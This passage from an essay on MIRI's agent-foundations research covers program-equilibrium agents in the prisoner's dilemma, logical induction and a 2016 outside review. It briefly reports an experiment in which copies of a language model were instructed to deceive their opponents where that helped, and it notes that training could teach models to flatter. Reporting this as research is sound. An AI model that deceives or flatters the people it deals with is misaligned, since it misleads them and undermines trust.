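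The table also shows why PrudentBot needs the extra axiom. At level 0 PrudentBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. If its second condition took level 0 into account, PrudentBot would fail its own test, and two copies would defect against each other from level 1 on.

A beginner with an idea for a new agent can therefore find out within minutes how it plays. The forum post *Yet more modal combat* proposed an agent that consults no third program such as DefectBot. It cooperates if a strong proof system proves that the opponent cooperates and a weaker one does not. Otherwise it defects. If the weak system is Peano arithmetic and the strong one adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the level method shows that the agent cooperates with its own copy and defects against CooperateBot, both desirable results. But the agent and FairBot defect against each other.

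Barasz and colleagues had proved that no such agent can do better. FairBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with it. So if an agent earns FairBot's cooperation, FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. An agent that considers only how its opponent plays against it can't distinguish the two, and must cooperate with both or neither.

Newcomers do have to learn some logic first. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the co-authors, expanded his notes from an introductory talk at a MIRIx workshop into *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a primer for new researchers. Its introduction, as MIRI quoted it in 2015, begins with the question of why so many MIRI papers cite a theorem from 1955.

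Learners still find the subject hard. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports that the match between two FairBots, which its writer had expected to be "the tutorial level", "felt more like a final boss". The post proposes a new FairBot based on Payor's lemma, which Critch had suggested as an alternative to Löb's theorem. The new FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates if the new FairBot's own cooperation is provable. The writer tried it against DefectBot only after publishing. Showing that the new FairBot defects in that match requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, and this seemed fatal to the new PrudentBot that the writer had proposed in the comments.

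A follow-up post in July 2026 was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The level method shows why the two programs are the same. If the new program cooperates at some level, it also cooperates at every lower one, so its own cooperation counts as provable at all of them. That leaves only the opponent's cooperation to prove, which is FairBot's condition. The feedback was quick and unambiguous once somebody ran the easiest match, which the writer had skipped. *How to read tableaux*, another post from that month, treats such matches as exercises in modal logic to work out on paper.

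### Who counts as the best player

Readers of LessWrong held a tournament in 2013, before the paper appeared. *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* invited them to submit programs in Scheme, a simple programming language. These were ordinary programs that had a time limit and could make random choices.

The 21 entries included some intricate strategies, but the three top scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Soares, who had not yet joined MIRI, came joint seventh. Three entries always cooperated but scored 24, 26 and 28, so luck clearly mattered. One reader ran the tournament another hundred times. The three programs that always cooperated now averaged about 26 each, and the best average went to a program that waited nine seconds before defecting against almost everyone. Its author added the delay so that opponents trying to simulate it would run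 out of time and get no points.

The result depended on the rule about time limits and on who else had entered. Several participants thought the random programs would do much worse in a second round, once people knew to look for them. A tournament like this is good at exposing bugs and weak strategies, but it does little to help decide what a rational agent should do.

Modal agents avoid the luck and the time limits, but the choice of opponents still matters. PrudentBot has the highest total in the table above, but Barasz and colleagues also described TrollBot, which cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. They also proved that for any two modal agents that play differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no modal agent can be best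 against every opponent.

Barasz and colleagues thought nobody would ever meet a TrollBot, and they considered PrudentBot "good enough" against opponents one might expect to encounter. But they couldn't turn this into a definition, and the first of their open problems is whether a natural and useful definition of optimality exists. Many boxes of the 2014 agenda contain the same kind of request. A newcomer can compute the result of any match but can't look up which set of results would make an agent the right one.

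They asked whether the theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and noted that even versions with a limited search might need intractably long computations. They said the theorems show only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

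### Agents with limited time

Quick results about modal agents may not have been much of an achievement, since MIRI had invented this way of studying decisions and hardly anyone else was using it. Critch's work on bounded agents partly addresses this doubt. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists the work as a 2019 article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Logicians could therefore judge the proof without caring about AI.

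Critch and colleagues used the theorem to study two agents with opposite defaults. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of $k$ characters on the proofs it considers. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent will defect. The limit matters even in simple matches. With $k = 10$, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

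For large $k$, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other and two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. If there is a short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy, CUPOD finds the proof and defects. The claim that it defects is therefore true if it has a short proof, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this implies that a proof exists.

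Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the question about DUPOC, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% guessed wrongly that the search would run out and the program would defect. This is encouraging for newcomers in one respect, because an outsider can understand the question in a few minutes and experts have no reliable intuition to give them a head start.

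The 2022 paper also lists ten open problems, and several are much better posed than most of the 2014 boxes. One is what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD with a large $k$. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but warn that the obvious argument from symmetry fails because the two programs are not perfect mirror images. Another is to write DUPOC in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, and see whether two copies can finish a match and cooperate on an ordinary computer. A third is whether a bounded PrudentBot exists.

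That last problem corrects the 2014 paper, in which Barasz and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for bounded versions of their agents. Critch and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this for all the theorems. After eight years of outside attention, the claim had become an open problem that a logician can work on. People can recognise a solution without sharing MIRI's views on rationality, but a solution would not show that real AI systems will ever exchange code they can trust.

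Critch and colleagues think such situations are becoming more common. One software system can already read another's code, and a company can read another's bylaws. The researchers suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a policy like DUPOC's, because openness could lead two institutions with a policy like CUPOD's to both defect. But this is an analogy, since nobody can check a company's culture the way a computer checks a proof.

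Programs can also cooperate without proofs. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld used a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other, but each step has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain, so the chain has an average length of $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 steps if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate. Any programmer can write and run this in an afternoon.

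### Language models as players

The theory has started to appear in research on AI agents. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation with itself from Löb's theorem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) report the main experiments with language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

They first tested whether models could read a strategy. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to get the correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the names of the strategies hidden and 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled, so it was mostly following the programs' logic rather than relying on names. Models did worse on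 programs that make random choices.

Next, they had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, each copy could see its opponent's last program and write a new one. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs themselves also received the opponent's code during play, but used it much less after the first game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, moving towards variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

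Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could end up stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that models from 2025 could read and write strategic code. They provide little evidence about FairBot, because the games were repeated. In a repeated game, players can reward and punish each other without reading any code, and that seems to be what the programs mostly did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used no formal verification, and they noted that writing about these strategies in the training data may have influenced the models. A direct test would have models write programs for a single round, where there is no past behaviour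 to respond to.

### Newcomb's problem

Barasz and colleagues compared their game to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that has divided decision theorists for decades. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

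Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, and taking both boxes gets you \$1,000 more whatever is there, so the theory recommends taking both.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome you should expect if you learn that you have taken it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get \$990,000 on average, and people who take both get \$11,000. So the theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

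A program that reads your program is a kind of predictor. If you submit DefectBot against FairBot, you get 1 point instead of 2, even though you can argue that defecting is always worth an extra point, because FairBot's move depends on what it can prove about your code. MIRI's researchers took cases like this as a reason to look for alternatives to both theories. But the programs don't settle the philosophical dispute, because a defender of causal decision theory can accept every theorem and say that choosing which program to submit causes the opponent's move, which makes it a different decision from choosing between boxes that are already filled.

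### A question set for language models

In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*, a set of questions in ordinary language for testing language models. They created it because AI agents will often interact with similar agents, and each will then have to consider that the other is likely to reason the same way. Some ways of reasoning about this may allow more cooperation than others.

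The set separates questions of capability from questions of attitude. A capability question has one answer that all decision theorists accept, even if they disagree about which theory is right. For instance, one could ask how accurate the predictor must be before evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. If the accuracy is $p$, the two choices have equal value when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

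so the answer is anything above 50.05%. An attitude question asks what one should actually do, and here the theorists disagree, so nobody can mark an answer as right or wrong. The most one can record is which theory a model's answers agree with.

Oesterheld and co-authors tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attitudes varied considerably between models but were consistent across types of question. Models that scored higher on capability tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. The models tested were from 2024 and are now far out of date, so it isn't clear that the pattern holds for current ones.

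The correlation between capability and support for evidential decision theory doesn't show that the theory is true. The models all learned from human writing, and stronger models may have absorbed more of the writing that favours one side, or their developers may have trained them in ways that affect both scores. A model could also answer every capability question correctly and still hold either view, as human experts do. The capability score is still useful for measuring whether a model understands the theories, and a newcomer can compute it in a day.

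Oesterheld now works on the harder half of this problem at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to his project description at MATS, a research fellowship, he wants to improve how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify and where progress depends on argument. Such questions arise in decision theory, theoretical alignment and the broad strategy of AI safety. He expects AI systems to advise people on them soon, but thinks the usual training may not help much and could even make models worse, for example by teaching them to flatter. Much of the work has been with Anthropic.

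The project has well-defined tasks for newcomers. Fellows build sets of questions, which requires some conceptual reasoning, or try out training methods and measure whether these raise models' scores. But where a question has no agreed answer, the score is only as good as somebody's judgement of what counts as a good argument, and another decision theorist might judge the same argument differently.

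## Logical uncertainty: how a vague question acquired a test

Logical uncertainty also began as a question without an agreed answer, but within about two years MIRI's researchers had a definition they could prove theorems about. The 2014 agenda asked how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Someone unsure of the output only has to think for longer, whereas if it depended on a coin toss, they would have to look at the coin.

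Mathematicians face this kind of uncertainty. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but they had no theory for working out by how much.

### Why ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, arithmetic alone proves it, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. Since "1 + 1 = 2" has probability 1, "the digit is a 7" must too. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "the digit is not a 7" probability 1, so "the digit is a 7" has probability 0. I. J. Good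 had recognised the problem by 1950.

One repair is to apply the rule only after somebody has proved the implication. Ian Hacking suggested a version of this in 1967, and Christiano another in 2014. But this leaves the probabilities undetermined before the proof, when the reasoner needs them. One can also ignore logic altogether. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with a reviewer that one can name one variable "$\phi$" and another "not $\phi$" and leave them unrelated. But such a distribution doesn't help anyone reason about $\phi$. The rules had to be weaker, but nobody knew which weaker rules were right.

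Researchers therefore wrote lists of properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen from the literature. For example, claims that the reasoner gives an 80% probability should turn out true about 80% of the time, and the reasoner should not be certain of anything without a proof.

A list like this can rule out bad proposals. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and a reasoner that uses it should start by giving a nonzero probability to all of them being true together. If a method treats the axioms as independent and gives each one 90%, a hundred of them together get about 0.003%, and the whole set gets zero. Soares pointed out that Solomonoff's method fails in this way when applied directly to a list of sentences.

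But no reasoner could have all the properties on the list, so it was not a success criterion, and someone had to decide which properties to give up. One property was that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general claim, with no exceptions, should approach certainty that the claim always holds. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method can do this while also avoiding certainty about unproved claims and meeting a weak form of consistency.

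### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a minimum standard. They used a sequence that grows extremely fast. The first number is $3^3$, or 27, the second is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. They thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know the third number's first digit.

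All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits follow Benford's law, in which the digit $d$ comes first with frequency $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$. That is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. A reasoner with no time to compute the number should therefore give "the $n$th number begins with a 1" a probability near 30.1%. It passes the Benford test if the probabilities it produces within the required time limit converge to $\log_{10} 2$ as $n$ grows.

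Anyone could now show that a proposal fails. A method that gives 50% to every sentence it can't settle converges to the wrong number, and so does one that treats the nine possible digits as equally likely, since it gives each about 11%.

It is easy to cheat, because a programmer can simply write 30.1% into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a general version, in which the reasoner must find the right probability for every sequence of sentences that looks to fast programs like tosses of a biased coin. To make "looks like" exact, suppose a program of $k$ bits picks out some of the sentences, and a fraction $r$ of the first $m$ it picks are provable. The sequence behaves like a coin with probability $p$ if, for some constant $c$ and every such program,

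$$|r - p| < \frac{c\,k\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

As $m$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so no program can keep picking sentences that are true more often than $p$. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that a few will pick a lucky series by chance. Genuine coin tosses would meet the condition with probability 1.

They also gave an algorithm and proved that it passes the general test. To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm runs through short programs that sort sentences into classes. It counts how often the sentences in each class have already turned out to be provable, then chooses the probability that best fits these counts, with a preference for simple classes. The proof covers the original test only if the first digits in the original sequence behave like coin tosses, which is conjectured but not proved.

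It was also unknown whether the algorithm's probabilities would ever settle down for a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted, and for its equivalents. Garrabrant and colleagues ended by asking whether any algorithm can pass the general test and also settle on a probability for every sentence, and whether those final probabilities can obey the ordinary laws of probability. Both questions are well posed, because they could be answered by an algorithm with a proof that it works, or by a proof that no such algorithm exists.

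### Two partial results

In April 2016 MIRI's researchers published two papers, each on half of the problem. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, was about logical relations between sentences. Earlier work had mostly described the beliefs of a reasoner who could think forever. A reasoner can reach perfect final beliefs and still have absurd ones on the way. For example, until it runs a program, it might be certain that the program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1.

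An inductively coherent reasoner must learn patterns in what is provable. If a program running in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, can identify a pattern, the reasoner must start using it "not much later" than the program does. For instance, it must learn that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1, even before it knows whether either claim is true.

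The other half was learning from frequencies. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied a forecaster that uses the results of smaller computations to predict the results of ones too large to run. It may have to make any number of further predictions before learning whether an early one was right.

The standard method in this area is to consult many experts, reduce an expert's weight after each mistake, and predict the weighted average. One reviewer asked why the researchers hadn't used it. Soares answered that it fails in an environment the paper had constructed for the purpose, where each fair coin toss determines a long run of results. If a toss comes up heads, the expert that always predicts 1 gets credit for the entire run, and by the end of the run the weighted average is almost 1, although the right prediction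 for the next toss is still 50%. Giving old evidence less weight doesn't solve the problem. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead scored experts only on selected predictions, far enough apart to be independent, so that an expert can't get credit repeatedly for one lucky toss. They proved that, under strong assumptions, their forecaster eventually makes the best possible predictions, but they had only "very weak bounds" on how long this takes.

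Soares thought neither algorithm was particularly interesting in itself, but he was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two halves didn't fit together. As a made-up example, suppose a program outputs 0 on 70% of odd inputs and 1 on 50% of inputs that end in 7. A learner that chooses a different record for each claim might give "it outputs 0 on input 87" a probability of 70% and "it outputs 1 on input 87" a probability of 50%, which add up to 120%. Scaling them down makes them logically consistent, but then neither matches the frequency the learner found. According to Soares, logical induction came out of later attempts to combine the advantages of the two approaches.

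### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues interpreted probabilities as prices in an imagined market that opens once a day and sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets the prices and must buy and sell shares at those prices.

The reasoner also receives a growing list of proved theorems. On day $n$ the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters.

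A trader is a program that calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, given all the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows only polynomially with $n$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling. Without this restriction, there might be no workable price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy whenever the price made the sentence true and sell whenever the price made it false. If the trader's orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

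To judge how well a trader is doing, one values its shares in every way that the theorems proved so far allow. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of \$2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" has been proved, the trader's holdings are worth \$3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and \$4 if it is false, so the trader is ahead by 53 cents or \$1.53. Both valuations count until someone proves or disproves the conjecture.

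A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. In symbols, the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

is bounded below but not above. Here $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. $D_n$ is the list of theorems on day $n$, and $W$ is any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the list and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

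The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

### Why a wrong price cannot last

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent \$4.50 on shares that could still be worthless as far as the list shows, and this is the most it can ever lose. On day 10 its ten shares are worth \$10 and have cost \$5. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so on day 1,000 it is \$500 ahead. Its gains have no limit, so these prices violate the criterion. The same argument works against a permanent price of 99 cents, although the trader then gains only a cent a day.

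Prices can't keep swinging either. If a price falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader can buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and gain at least 20 cents each time. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought ten times as many shares each round, it would still profit every round, but its possible losses would grow without limit, and that doesn't count as exploiting the market. So the price of every sentence must eventually settle, including sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

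A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B on its own. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents cost \$5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every valuation, even if nobody ever proves either sentence on its own.

The most impressive results are about sentences that won't be proved until much later. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can check each input by running the program, but the check might take a million days. If the day-$n$ price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the check to finish, collect a gain of at least 5 cents, and then look for another. So the day-$n$ price of the $n$th claim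 must approach \$1, however long the checks take. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them, without waiting for proofs of the rest.

A similar argument shows that prices come to match frequencies. Suppose no fast method predicts certain very late digits of pi, and the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader that sells these shares receives 15 cents each time and pays out \$1 one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. The general Benford test required this kind of learning. A logical inductor also settles on a probability for every sentence, and these final probabilities obey the laws of probability. The two questions from 2015 therefore had a positive answer, in slightly different terms.

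Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion for any list of theorems that a computer can generate. Their program combines all the traders into one "trading firm", which includes more of them each day and gives each a budget that limits its losses. The program then sets prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny gain that day. The firm could exploit these prices if any single trader could, so preventing the firm from exploiting them also prevents every trader from doing so.

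### How good a definition is it?

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of the seventeen properties on their list. It had to be computable, and it had to be hard to exploit in practice. They then proved that ten more properties follow.

This is their main reason for thinking that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, and they compared it to the classic Dutch book argument for probability theory. In that argument, a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a theorem that the reasoner doesn't. They kept the idea but considered only traders that run in polynomial time, so the reasoner doesn't have to know all of mathematics.

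"Logical Induction" admits that people could disagree about how well its algorithm achieves some of the desired properties, since many hold only in the limit. The algorithm also limits its traders to polynomial time, which is convenient but not necessary. Stricter limits would make the reasoner faster, but it would detect fewer patterns.

Nobody reading the 2014 agenda could have aimed at this criterion, because nobody had thought of it yet. *Logical Induction* both stated it and met it. Until then, researchers got feedback from smaller tests, such as whether a method converged to 30.1% or was fooled by a run of identical results. Someone who knew computability, logic and probability well could have worked on the two questions of October 2015 without any opinion about AI. But a beginner who needed a year to learn the background would have been too late, because *Logical Induction* appeared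 in September 2016.

### Speed and decisions

The criterion does not limit how long the reasoner may take to become sensible. No trader can make unlimited gains in a finite number of days, so the prices could be absurd for the first billion days and still meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no computable formula can give a deadline by which every theorem's price must come close to \$1. If there were one, you could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence is provable, you eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price settles below \$1, so you eventually see it miss a deadline that every theorem meets. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can decide whether any given sentence is provable. Individual logical inductors may still be fast on particular kinds of problem,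 and Garrabrant and colleagues suggested the trade-off between running time and speed of learning as a source of open problems.

A logical inductor also can't focus its computation on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because it works through every possible trader by brute force. An agent with limited time needs to focus on the facts that matter for its next decision.

Decision theory also needs sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and the criterion doesn't guarantee them. In 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that are not modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion follows logically from assuming it is false. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such cases while the question is open, but "Logical Induction" could not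 prove that it does. The agent choosing between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills faces the same difficulty when it asks what would happen if its program had a different output.

They did describe an experiment that a programmer could try. The programmer would pick a narrow area of reasoning, write a collection of simple, fast traders, and use standard approximation methods such as gradient descent to find prices that are nearly stable. The programmer could then measure whether the prices come to follow logical patterns. They called this an empirical question that "remains to be tested".

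### Insiders and local groups

The Benford paper was partly the work of outsiders. Three of its six authors gave the University of California, Los Angeles, as an affiliation, including Garrabrant, who also listed MIRI. Demski listed MIRI and the University of Southern California, and two authors gave no institution. *Logical Induction*, by contrast, had five authors, all at MIRI. It acknowledges contributions from people at MIRI's summer fellows programme and in three MIRIx groups, including one in Los Angeles and one on Discord, but does not specify what they contributed.

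A year later, the same five researchers briefly restated the criterion in terms of the stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). In his 2016 comments, Soares wrote that progress on logical uncertainty had already led to some new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage.

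## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

In 2016, while MIRI's researchers were writing up logical induction, Open Philanthropy was trying to find out how good their work was. Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering giving MIRI about \$1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI's work often fell outside any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy knew of few people who were clearly qualified to assess it, so it organised its own review. The review became a well-documented test of whether qualified outsiders could judge agent foundations.

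### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous eighteen months. Two were the April 2016 papers on logical uncertainty, *Inductive Coherence* and the one about forecasting with unbounded delays. The third was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. The fourth was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about software that checks proofs. The fifth was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", from which she later developed a research programme.

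Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so these were not simply MIRI's five best results. It wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with, since he was one of its technical advisers.

The other three advisers were Olah, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Each paper had two outside reviewers, except the theorem-proving paper, which had one because people with the right background were hard to find. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who were its only reviewers. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's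 agenda and why it might matter for safety. At the end, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to discuss their findings.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the outside reviewers to judge how new and how difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He left the question of AI risk to the advisers. This division was sensible because a specialist with no opinion about superintelligence can still estimate how long a graduate student would need to prove a theorem.

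### Soares's forecasts

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the verdicts. Soares published his predictions in September 2016 as an appendix to his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with what they wrote, taken mostly from Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

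| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | One did not find the results "particularly interesting", and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the main proof, and the other thought the conclusions added "very little" to what was known |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Opinions were very mixed |
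| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | The only reviewer called the results "an important milestone" |

The reviewers didn't have to choose between Soares's three words, so scoring his predictions takes some judgement. He did well on *Inductive Coherence*, and also predicted the main complaint about it, that the mathematics was correct but it wasn't clear what problem it solved. He predicted that people would accuse the delays paper of ignoring standard simplifications, and they did. But he had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws, and he gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of the kind of verdict it received.

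Soares also considered the two April papers a single result, so reviewers who read only one of them saw half of it. His list had included a paper on reflective oracles, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, but it was not among the five papers Open Philanthropy reviewed.

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not the work was good. If so, a lukewarm review is weak evidence of the work's quality. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers. Soares was more hopeful about the advisers and gave a 45% chance that they would consider *Inductive Coherence* good progress on MIRI's own terms.

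### The theorem-proving paper

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal system in which computers can check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar used it to reason about its own proofs. They had in mind a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. A system like HOL cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorems, so Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of levels. A program that can go through $n$ rounds of checking installs one that can go through $n-1$. Each extra level requires assuming that one more enormous set, called an inaccessible cardinal, exists. Their prototype proved the necessary theorems automatically.

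Soares had expected most reviewers not to understand this, and a few to dismiss it as impossible "because something something Gödel", but the reviewer explained why Gödel's theorems don't rule it out and compared the paper with several earlier systems. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The review also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program, and that the authors seemed not to have built a working proof checker inside HOL. Soares agreed, and said that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

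The paper probably did well partly because it belonged to an established field. Theorem proving has its own conferences, and one had already accepted the paper. Specialists can also compare a new system with existing ones. As Soares recalled, the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, so the reviewer could judge it without deciding whether MIRI was right about AI.

However, the delays paper was also in an established field, online learning, which studies programs that make a series of predictions and learn from the results. Its reviews were the worst of the three published sets. One difference is that Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, while Soares admitted that the researchers who wrote the delays paper "aren't natives to this subfield".

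One favourable outside review is also weak evidence, since a second specialist might have been less enthusiastic. An adviser thought this work looked like the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, but said they were not well qualified to judge it. The result is not very encouraging for beginners, because very few people could have started the paper that an outsider could assess most confidently.

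### A gap in a proof

The algorithm in the delays paper compares two forecasters on a test series of predictions, spaced so that each result is known before the next prediction. The proof treats the running difference between their scores as a random walk that drifts in favour of the better forecaster. The first outside reviewer found three problems in a lemma that the main theorem depended on.

One concern was that the length of the test series depends on how events turn out, so just learning that the series has a fifth item may reveal something about the outcomes. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin until the first tail and then stops, a fifth toss means the first four were heads. The lemma needed the record of the series to reveal nothing extra about the next outcome, and the reviewer couldn't see why this was true.

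Another problem was that the proof used a random threshold in an inequality that limits the probability of a random quantity reaching a fixed threshold. For example, the chance of rolling at least 6 with a fair die is one in six, but if you set the threshold after the roll, at whatever number the die shows, the chance of reaching it is 100%. The reviewer suggested first proving the result for every fixed threshold.

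The third problem was an unproved assertion that the quantities in the lemma form a Markov chain, in which each quantity depends on the past only through the one before it.

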